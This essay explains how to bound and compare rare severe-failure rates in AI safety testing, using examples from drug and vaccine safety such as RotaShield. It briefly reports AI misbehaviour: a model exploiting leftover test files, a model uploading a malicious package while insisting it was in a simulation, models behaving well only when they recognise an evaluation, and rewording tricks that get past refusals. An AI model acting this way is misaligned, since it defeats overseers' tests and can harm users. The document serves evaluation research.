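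Self-assessment flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations on Claude Fable 5, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. Those percentages are relative to what a stronger classifier flagged, because nobody knows the true number of harmful conversations. If that classifier found only half of them, and self-assessment caught none of the others, self-assessment's true detection rate would be 39%. The false-positive rate is uncertain too, since some of the "false" flags may be harmful conversations that the classifier missed. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

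According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), the share of violations caught at the same false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model tested to 96% for the largest. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, supplied the training examples, so Claude may have inherited that model's blind spots. The report also notes that a model that deceives a user in its reply could lie in its assessment. In its general advice on evaluations, Anthropic suggests considering a different model for grading than the one being tested.

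According to 凤凰网, Anthropic handles false alarms by grouping each day's flags by organization and referring organizations with repeated high-priority flags to its safety staff. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest customer with 100 conversations a day would get one false flag on average, and almost never ten if the errors were independent. But the errors are often correlated, for example when a security researcher asks alarming questions all day. Grouping is also much less useful for catching a rare failure by the model itself, which may happen only once, to one customer.

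### What case review adds

Noren and colleagues' framework covers four areas: defining the problem and building the test set, calculating performance at realistic event rates, checking robustness, and fitting the software into people's work. They also recommend setting performance targets that reflect how serious each kind of error is. They propose complementing the statistics with structured case-level examination, in which people systematically study individual cases.

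One of their three examples is software that removed people's names from adverse event reports, where a missed name could have exposed a patient. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* reports an in-depth review of the rare misses, which found that most did not compromise confidentiality. The miss rate alone could not have shown this. For an AI safety test, the same approach would mean reading every confirmed severe failure, every known miss and a sample of the false alarms, and answering the same written questions about each.

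Drug safety reviewers have long used written questions to judge whether a drug caused an event. The Naranjo scale has ten questions, each scored from −1 to +2. A total of 9 or more counts as a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 as "probable", 1 to 4 as "possible", and 0 or less as "doubtful". The World Health Organization and its Uppsala Monitoring Centre use categories without points: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, and two for reports with too little information. To rate a case "certain", a reviewer needs plausible timing, no other likely explanation, and a plausible recovery after the patient stops the drug.

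Neither scale removes the need for judgment. Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, compared AI-assisted Naranjo scores with experts' scores for 1,562 drug-event pairs. The two agreed 85.4% of the time on whether something else could have caused the event. But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.269, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced 80% agreement.

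Reviewers often lack the information they need to judge a case. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) had experts score 723 drug safety reports. The experts gave no points for timing in 99% of them because treatment dates were missing, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 often inferred from context that the timing fit. AI testers usually have a full transcript and can repeat the event, so they can directly answer many of the questions that such reports leave open.

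### Reviewing a model failure

Six of the Naranjo questions have fairly natural counterparts for AI models. The point values come from the drug scale, and nobody has calibrated them for models.

| Question about a drug | Points | Question about a model failure |
|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports? | +1 if yes | Have testers confirmed this failure in this model before? |
| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 if yes, −1 if no | Does the transcript show the model causing it? |
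| Did the patient improve after stopping? | +1 if yes | Does it disappear with another model in the same setup? |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 if yes, −1 if no | Does it recur when testers rerun the input? |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 if yes, +2 if no | Could the test environment or other software have caused it? |
| Is there objective evidence? | +1 if yes | Do logs or the final state of the system confirm it? |

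Before answering these questions, reviewers should remove duplicates. A logging error may record one run twice, or two graders may file the same run separately. Separate runs that fail in the same way are not duplicates, even if they share a cause.

Reviewers can see what the model did in the transcript, but they need the state of the system to tell whether its actions took effect. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. Similarly, an agent that claims to have deleted a customer's records may have deleted nothing.

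Next, testers can rerun the same input from the same starting point. The elicitation probability is the chance that a single run of a fixed input produces the failure. If it is 1%, 100 reruns have a 37% chance of all passing, so a failure that doesn't recur may still be real. The reruns help explain the case but don't belong in the original failure rate, because testers chose that input after seeing it fail.

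Faulty test environments are common enough that reviewers should look for them every time. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an advantage on some internal tests by reading files left over from earlier runs, and it recommends starting each run in a clean environment. One of its models initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, then 95% after the company fixed errors in the grading and the tasks and gave the model less restrictive surrounding software. If a fault invalidates a failure, testers should also discard the passes it could have affected, or the failure rate will look too low.

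A faulty environment doesn't always excuse the model's behavior, though. In one of the incidents The Next Web describes, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had access to the real internet during an exercise and uploaded a malicious software package. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. Its disregard of that evidence is a finding about the model, even though the internet access was a fault in the setup.

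An agent consists of a model and the software around it, which supplies instructions, passes on tool calls and may limit what the model can do. Testers can find out which of the two causes a failure by changing one at a time. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder in 12 of 200 reruns. With the same model in different software, this happens in none of 200 reruns, and with a different model in the original software, it happens in 11 of 200. The software is then the likely cause, perhaps because it cuts off long folder names. The failure still counts against the complete product, but it is weak evidence of how the model would behave in other software.

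Developers have an incentive to dismiss failures during case review, since each dismissal improves the reported result. They can limit this bias by listing the permitted reasons for exclusion before the test, hiding the model's name from reviewers where possible, and publishing the failure counts from both before and after review. Failures whose cause remains unclear should stay in the count, as should those of doubtful severity.

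## What a test with no severe failures shows

A test may have no confirmed severe failures after grading and case review. This result can only set an upper limit on the plausible true failure rate, and that limit depends mainly on the number of runs.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each run has the same probability $p$ of a severe failure, and that the runs are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for another. A run passes with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ runs pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

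$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand gave doctors this "rule of three" in 1983, in an article titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on that risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

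Model A, the invented model with no severe failures in 10,000 runs, has an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on its severe failure rate. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 300 severe failures. A's true rate may be far lower or even zero, so this isn't a forecast.

Real tests of behavior can be smaller than that. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another model review them for eight kinds of misleading behavior. If one of those kinds had never appeared, the upper bound on its rate would have been about 730 per million sessions.

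The bound is higher if the grader misses failures. If the grader has sensitivity $s$, a run produces a detected failure with probability $sp$, so the bound becomes $3/(sn)$. For model A, the bound rises from 300 to 333 per million if the grader catches 90% of failures, and to 600 per million if it catches half.

### Exact bounds for zero or a few failures

The rule of three is an approximation, and it only works when there are no failures. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published an exact method in 1934 that works for any number. If $k$ of $n$ runs fail, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the rate $p_U$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

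$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p_U^{\,j}\,(1-p_U)^{n-j} = 0.05.$$

With no failures, only the first term remains, and the solution is $p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n}$. Otherwise, software can find $p_U$ as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. For 10,000 runs, the bounds are:

| Severe failures in 10,000 runs | Observed rate per million | 95% upper bound per million |
|---|---|---|
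| 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 100 | 474 |
| 2 | 200 | 629 |
| 3 | 300 | 775 |
| 5 (model B) | 500 | 1,051 |

A single failure therefore raises the bound considerably. If reviewers wrongly blamed one of A's failures on the test environment, the bound should have been 474 instead of 300. The test would then need about 15,800 runs to bring the bound back to 300.

After zero failures, the usual margin of error, which relies on the normal distribution, gives a useless interval from 0% to 0%. The Clopper-Pearson method, by contrast, is too cautious. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) explains that its intervals contain the true rate at least as often as stated, and can do so more often. For example, if a model's true failure rate were 4 in 10,000, the 95% upper bound from 10,000 runs would be too low only when no run failed, which would happen 1.8%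 of the time rather than 5%.

Many papers report a two-sided interval, which also has a lower limit. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases (3.6%), with an exact 95% interval of 1.94% to 6.10%. For Claude alone, they found three in 90 (3.3%), with an interval of 0.69% to 9.43%. The rates are almost the same, but the second interval is about twice as wide. A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, so its upper limit after zero failures is about $3.7/n$, or 369 per million for model A. Readers therefore need to know whether an interval is one-sided or two-sided.

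Neither kind gives the probability that the true rate is below the limit. That requires a prior, a statement of how likely each rate seemed before the test. Two common priors meant to assume very little give different answers for model A. If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after the test is 100 failures per million and the 95% limit is 300. With the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, the estimate is 50 and the limit is 192.

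*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for a prior based on what people know, and warns that cautious bounds can backfire when used in later calculations. For an AI model, the obvious source for this prior is its predecessor's record, but that helps only if the two models are similar.

One such problem is that adding bounds together compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose that testers look for ten kinds of severe failure in the same 10,000 runs and find none. The bound for each kind is 300 failures per million, so adding the ten bounds gives 3,000. But the runs contained no severe failure of any kind, so the bound on the total is also 300 per million.

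### How often an unsafe model would pass

Testers can also choose a failure rate $p$ that they consider unacceptable and ask how often a model with that rate would pass a test of $n$ runs. Such a pass is a false certification, and its probability is $(1-p)^n$. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated this probability for public sets of test prompts. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 harmful requests. A model that fails once in every 1,000 runs would complete all 520 without a failure 59.4% of the time.

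| True failure rate | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A test needs about 2,995 independent prompts to keep false certification below 5% when the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and about 4,600 to keep it below 1%. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur audited has 2,100. But only 299 prompts are needed to meet the 5% standard when the true rate is 1 in 100, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many. Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks can rule out common failures, though they are far too small to rule out rare ones, and therefore rejects the view that they are close to worthless.

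The audit compares sample sizes, not the quality of the prompts. The eight sets don't all measure the same thing. XSTest, the smallest, uses 250 safe prompts to find models that refuse too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes both because developers cite them to support the same kind of decision. The audit also covers the separate task of showing that one model is safer than another, which needs many more prompts.

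### How much a clean result should change beliefs

The strength of a clean result, meaning one with no failures, also depends on how often a safe model would produce it. Kaur compares two hypotheses: an unsafe model with failure rate $p_u$ and a safer one with rate $p_s = r\,p_u$, where $r$ is less than 1. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

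The likelihood ratio for a test with no severe failures is the chance that the unsafe model passes every run, divided by the chance that the safer one does. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence that the tested model is the safer one.

Kaur usually sets $r$ at 0.5, because a 50% reduction in harm is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. With 520 prompts and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely would still give the unsafe one a 44% chance after a clean result. If the safer model never failed, the ratio would equal the false certification probability, 0.594, and that chance would be 37%.

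To get the ratio down to a chosen threshold $\tau$, a test needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)}$$

independent runs. A tenfold shift toward the safer hypothesis ($\tau = 0.1$) takes 458 runs if the unsafe model fails once in 100 runs, 4,602 if it fails once in 1,000, and 46,049 if it fails once in 10,000. How large a shift testers should demand depends on how costly it would be to release an unsafe model.

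Every developer can afford only so many runs. If the most it can afford is $N_{\max}$, the same formula gives the lowest failure rate at which a clean result can reach the threshold:

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}.$$

Kaur proves two theorems: some affordable test can produce a clean result that meets the threshold if the failure rate is above this boundary, but none can if the rate is below it, however varied the prompts are. With 100,000 runs, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000 for a twofold shift in the odds and about 1 in 22,000 for a tenfold shift. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is below the boundary, because nobody has reliable rates for harms such as help with biological weapons. For any harm that is below it, Kaur advises developers to stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

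The theorems are simple algebra, as Kaur acknowledges, so their usefulness depends on whether the assumptions fit. The figure of 100,000 runs is a guess about budgets. For short prompts that a computer can grade, ten million runs may be affordable, which would move the twofold boundary to about 1 in 7 million, but ten million distinct prompts are much harder to obtain. For agents that work for hours on each task, even 100,000 runs may not be feasible.

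Kaur also notes that a stricter grader can raise a harm's failure rate above the boundary by counting borderline replies as failures. This helps less than it seems to when the concern is severe failures. If a test finds neither borderline nor severe failures in 10,000 runs, the upper bound on severe failures is still 300 per million. Testers could lower that bound only if they knew how the two rates were related.

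### When one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result

If exactly one run fails, the likelihood ratio becomes

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The failure itself favors the unsafe hypothesis by a factor of $1/r$, which is 2 when $r$ is 0.5. The other $n-1$ runs passed, which favors the safer one. With 520 runs, the two results shift the odds by these factors:

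| Failure rate of the unsafe model | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 toward safer | 6.8 toward safer |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 toward safer | 1.8 toward safer |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 toward safer | 1.5 toward unsafe |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 toward safer | 1.95 toward unsafe |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 toward safer | 1.99 toward unsafe |

The two results are equally strong when the unsafe model's rate is approximately

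$$p^{\times} \approx \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}.$$

For 520 runs this is 1 in 750, and for 100,000 runs it is about 1 in 144,000. In both cases, the unsafe model would fail 0.7 times on average. So when a test is so small that even an unsafe model would probably pass, a single failure is stronger evidence than a pass.

Kaur emphasizes that above the crossing rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. Kaur's example is a rate of 1 in 100, where a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale. The comparison is correct but easy to misread, because at that rate even a single failure favors the safer model. The unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 runs on average. The unsafe rate must be between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375 for a failure to count against the model and a clean result to outweigh it.

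All of this concerns how often a model fails. Whether it can produce a given output at all is a separate question, and one reproduced failure is nearly enough to answer it. If a model has once given working instructions for a poison, no number of refusals can show that it is unable to do so.

### Why prompts from one template count for less

The bounds so far assume independent runs, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template, for example by changing only the name of the chemical in a request for help with poisoning. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so 25 versions provide less information than 25 unrelated prompts.

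Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts per template, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results within a template are, from 0 if sharing a template makes no difference to 1 if all prompts from a template succeed or fail together. The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise estimate of the failure rate.

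Suppose model A's 10,000 runs came from 400 templates with 25 versions each, and $\rho$ is 0.1. The design effect is $1 + 24 \times 0.1 = 3.4$, so the effective sample size is about 2,941. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1,020 severe failures per million, instead of 300.

That bound is rough, because the design effect measures how much an estimated rate varies, not how likely a test is to have zero failures. For clustered tests, Kaur recommends methods such as a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate. With the same $\rho$, the bound under that model is about 610 per million, roughly double the original.

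Finding $\rho$ is harder. If no run failed, all the results are the same, so testers can't tell from them whether failures would have clustered. They could estimate $\rho$ from milder failures, but those may cluster differently. Or they could assume the worst case, a $\rho$ of 1, and treat the test as 400 runs, which raises the bound to 7,500 per million.

Repeated runs of a single prompt have the same problem. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful prompts. It used a weak prior that the model would refuse each prompt either nearly always or almost never, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of 0.5. If that value were right, ten runs of each prompt would have a design effect of 5.5, and the 1,000 runs would provide about as much information as 180 independent ones.

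Repeating a prompt is also unlikely to find a failure that the prompt very rarely triggers. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a failure with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each run, which ten runs would miss 99.999% of the time.

Sampling each prompt repeatedly can make a published count hard to interpret. According to Kaur, Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. If each prompt counts as one trial, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card didn't include how many of those were judged more harmful.

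Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more to them. If one harmful response out of five was enough for a prompt to count, there were between four and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. According to the card, one of the four prompts succeeded in about half of its samples, which suggests that failures clustered by prompt. Anthropic's *Claude 2* announcement described the model as "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3 on an internal test, but gave no counts.

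### Testing the test on a known unsafe model

Testers can get more from a clean result by using a method that is better at exposing unsafe models. Suppose that a skilled team spends a week trying to make a model help with a cyberattack. Kaur describes such a campaign with two probabilities: $q_1$, the chance that it succeeds against an unsafe model, and $q_0$, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. If $n$ independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

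$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1 (invented values), one campaign that finds no severe failure multiplies the odds of the safe hypothesis over the unsafe one by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean runs to shift the odds as much if the unsafe model failed once in 1,000 runs and the safer one once in 2,000.

But if a campaign breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure is no evidence of whether the model is safe, even if its success rate is high. With $q_1$ at 0.9 and $q_0$ at 0.85, five failed campaigns together shift the odds by a factor of 7.6, less than a single failed campaign does in the first example. For this reason, Kaur objects to judging attack methods by their success rate alone.

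To measure $q_1$, testers need a positive control, a model they know to be unsafe in the relevant way. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. To estimate $q_0$, testers also need a model they have good reason to consider safe, and safety is harder to establish.

The estimates may be poor if testers run only a few campaigns. For example, if nine out of ten campaigns succeed against the positive control, the exact 95% interval for $q_1$ is 0.56 to nearly 1. If $q_1$ were 0.56 and $q_0$ were still 0.1, one failed campaign would shift the odds by a factor of two instead of nine.

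Testers also have to count campaigns rather than prompts. An attacker who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last reply, has completed one campaign. A second independent campaign has to start over with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. Kaur thinks the most likely way for testers to misuse this method in their own favor is to count the prompts as separate trials.

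The control may also differ from the model being tested. If the tested model recognizes evaluations and behaves well in them, while the control does not, $q_1$ will be too high and the clean result will look stronger than it is. Campaigns are also best suited to failures that an attacker can cause. They provide less information about an agent that deletes the wrong file once in 10,000 ordinary tasks, unless the testers can make that mistake more common.

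### Differences between the test and real use

A confidence bound applies only to the kind of inputs in the test. Suppose 1% of real conversations are in languages the test left out, and the model fails severely in 1% of those. That would cause 100 severe failures per million conversations, and testers wouldn't find any of them even with a billion runs in the languages they included.

More generally, let $c$ be the share of real uses that resemble the test. A clean test limits the failure rate only in that share, so without further assumptions the overall rate could be as high as

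$$c\,\frac{3}{n} + (1-c).$$

For model A, even if 99.9% of real uses resembled the test, the other 0.1% could add as many as 1,000 failures per million uses to the original bound of 300. More runs lower only the bound for uses that resemble the test. To lower the bound for the rest, testers have to cover more kinds of use or find other reasons to think the model is safe in them.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions that real users had asked chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, prompts from the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' questions. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, which is expected of collections of harmful requests. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks, so the study didn't measure how well the benchmarks represent those. Attackers get past refusals by putting a request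 in the past tense, translating it or presenting it as role-play, so a model with no severe failures on one wording may still fail on another.

Developers can also weaken a test by using it to improve the model. If they fix every failure and then run the same prompts again, a clean result may show only that the fixes worked on those prompts. The rule of three would still give a bound of $3/n$, but the prompts would no longer be a fair sample even of the inputs they came from. A new bound requires prompts that the developers didn't use while making the fixes.

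## Comparing two systems on a rare failure

Many safety claims are that a new model fails less often than its predecessor or a competitor's model. Supporting such a claim takes far more runs than putting an upper bound on one model's failure rate, because chance affects both counts and the test has to detect a difference that may be smaller than either rate.

### How many runs a comparison needs

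Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Trial designers usually aim for 80%. If an older model fails at rate $p_1$ and a newer one at a lower rate $p_2$, each model needs about this many runs:

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $z_\alpha$ sets the risk of announcing an improvement that doesn't exist. It is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The power determines $z_\beta$, which is 0.842 for 80%. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%,

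$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,(0.0099+0.004975)}{0.005^2} \approx 3{,}680.$$

Kaur gives almost the same figure, and 4,670 for a two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction. The table shows the runs per model for other one-sided comparisons.

| Older model's failure rate | Newer model's rate is 20% lower | Half as high | One tenth as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 27,600 | 3,680 | 830 |
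| 1 in 1,000 | 278,000 | 37,100 | 8,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 million | 371,000 | 84,000 |

The numbers in the last column are somewhat too low because the formula relies on the normal distribution, which fits poorly when the newer model fails only about once.

Detecting a halving takes about 37 failures from the older model and 18 from the newer one, whatever the rates are. If the older model's failure rate is 1%, that means 7,360 runs across the two models, about 25 times the 299 clean runs needed to put an upper bound of 1% on a single model's failure rate.

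Public test sets are too small to compare two systems on a rare failure. Kaur calculated the power of eight sets to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, which ranged from 14.9% for XSTest to 59.3% for SafetyBench. AdvBench has a power of 22.6%, so a developer whose new model failed half as often as the old one would usually be unable to show it. But if the older model fails 8% of the time, half of the sets have enough power to detect a halving.

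Running both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. McNemar's test then compares the models using only the prompts where one fails and the other passes. In the best case, the newer model fails only on prompts where the older one also fails, and about 1,350 prompts are enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. If the two models fail on unrelated prompts, using the same prompts for both barely reduces the number needed.

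*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) planned a paired comparison of models with and without an added safety layer. The study needed at least 197 conversations per model to detect a Cohen's *h* of 0.20, an effect size it describes as small to moderate. An *h* of 0.20 is roughly the difference between 50% and 60% for a common outcome, or between 1% and 4% for a rare failure. A fall from 1% to 0.5% has an *h* of only 0.06. Testers who borrow a conventional effect size may therefore plan a study that is too small to detect the improvement they care about.

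### Exact tests for small counts

When there are only a few failures, testers can use Fisher's exact test instead of an approximation. It calculates how likely each possible split of the observed failures between the two models would be if both had the same failure rate.

Model A, from the invented example, had no severe failures in 10,000 runs, and model B had five. If their true rates were the same, each of the five failures would be equally likely to come from either model. The chance that all five came from B would be

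$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 0.031.$$

This is the one-sided p-value. A two-sided test also counts the chance that all five came from A, which doubles the p-value to about 0.06. By the usual 5% standard, A is significantly safer in the one-sided test but not the two-sided one, so testers have to choose one before they see any results.

Zero severe failures for A against five for B gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.03, whether each model had 500 runs or five million. But the p-value would rise to 0.06 if reviewers blamed just one of B's severe failures on the test environment. The difference in overall failures, 200 for A and 100 for B, has a p-value below one in a million, so the evidence that B fails less often overall is much stronger than the evidence that A has fewer severe failures.

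Zero failures against five is the smallest significant difference, so even a new model that never fails can't be shown to be safer until the old one has failed five times. Each model needs about $6.7/p_1$ runs for an 80% chance of seeing those five failures, where $p_1$ is the old model's failure rate. If that rate is 1 in 10,000, each model needs 67,000 runs. By comparison, 30,000 runs without a failure would put an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on a single model's failure rate.

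### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal safety

*PresenceBench* tested the same four models in two setups. In one, the model received a description of the user's state and a policy for responding to it. In the other, it received neither. Human raters found safety failures in 6 of 72 cases with the description and policy, and in 1 of 72 without them. The difference was not statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.116).

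The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points. The policy may have made no difference, or it may have caused an extra safety failure in every six or seven cases. If the observed rates were true, the study would have needed about 147 cases per setup for 80% power, roughly twice as many as it had. *PresenceBench* presents the result as a reason for further study and doesn't claim that the policy is harmless.

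Two other evaluations are also careful about small samples. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for a correlation across six models and calls the result inconclusive, with a p-value of 0.77 and an interval for the correlation from about −0.85 to +0.70. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether computer-using agents disclose private information, reports the smallest differences it could have detected. It treats comparisons between types of failure as descriptive only, because one type has 18 cases.

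To show that a new model is about as safe as the old one, testers have to choose a margin $\delta$, the largest increase in the failure rate they would accept. The upper confidence limit for the difference then has to be below that margin. If both models fail at the same rate $p$, each needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\;2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

runs. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a margin of half that rate, this comes to about 495,000 runs per model. Two clean results are much weaker evidence. If each model passes 10,000 runs without a severe failure, either could still fail 300 times per million uses more often than the other.

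### RotaShield and the harm that trials missed

Vaccine regulators faced this problem in the late 1990s. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea in young children, and at the time it put about 50,000 American children in hospital each year. In August 1998, regulators approved the first US rotavirus vaccine, Wyeth's RotaShield.

The trials had given slight evidence of a rare side effect called intussusception, in which one section of the bowel folds into the next and blocks it. Across 27 trials of several candidate vaccines, there were five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 who received a placebo, according to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

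The rate was more than twice as high with a vaccine, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Vaccinated infants made up 68% of the total, so even if the vaccines were harmless, at least five of the six cases would have occurred in vaccinated infants 39% of the time. Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself. At the risk CDC later estimated, one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, it would have caused about one case among them. The five cases in vaccinated infants were also partly misleading, because all of them followed a second or third dose, while the risk later proved to be highest after the first.

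RotaShield's package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and a federal advisory committee asked for monitoring. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* describes the 15 cases that the national system for spontaneous reports about vaccines had received by July 7, 1999. Twelve infants fell ill within a week of a dose, eight needed surgery, and one had 18 centimeters of bowel removed. All the infants recovered.

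Chance alone could explain the fifteen reports. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June, and 14 to 16 infants would be expected to develop intussusception within a week of a dose by coincidence. The system had 11 reports of cases within a week of a dose. But doctors don't report every case, and early data from two other studies suggested a risk. At the health provider Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 50. The rate in Minnesota was similar.

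CDC acknowledged that neither study had enough power to establish a difference. It recommended postponing vaccination anyway, partly because the next rotavirus season was months away in most of the country and more data would arrive before then.

Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 healthy ones. Between three and 14 days after the first dose, the odds of intussusception were about 22 times as high as for unvaccinated infants, with a confidence interval from 9.6 to 48.9. They estimated that the vaccine would cause one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated.

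Wyeth withdrew RotaShield in October 1999, and the advisory committee dropped its recommendation of the vaccine on October 22. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* noted that this decision might not suit countries where rotavirus was a greater danger. But *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) reports that some developing countries were reluctant to test a vaccine that had left the US market.

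### The RotaTeq trial

Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and designed a trial to check it for the same harm before approval. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, describe the design. About 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries received either the vaccine or a placebo. The primary safety hypothesis was that RotaTeq would not increase the risk of intussusception within 42 days of any dose. To satisfy it, the trial had to meet two conditions:

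- The number of cases among vaccinated infants never reached a stopping boundary during the trial.
- At the end, the upper 95% confidence limit for the relative risk (the risk with the vaccine divided by the risk with the placebo) was 10 or less.

A limit of 10 was stricter than it sounds because Merck expected only about eight cases among 60,000 infants. With eight cases, the limit would be low enough only if the vaccine group had at most four. The trial would therefore start with 60,000 infants and add groups of 10,000, up to a total of 100,000, until it met the second condition.

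Staff contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose. A committee that didn't know which infants had received the vaccine checked each possible case against written criteria. An independent safety board then learned each infant's group and compared the running totals with the boundary. The trial reached the boundary if the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk rose above 1. Six cases with the vaccine and none with the placebo would reach it by an exact test, but five and none would not. Another boundary covered the first week after each dose, when RotaShield's risk had been highest.

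Merck chose not to correct for checking after every case, because a false alarm seemed better than a missed harm. In simulations, a harmless vaccine reached a boundary 6% of the time, while a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk reached one 85% to 91% of the time.

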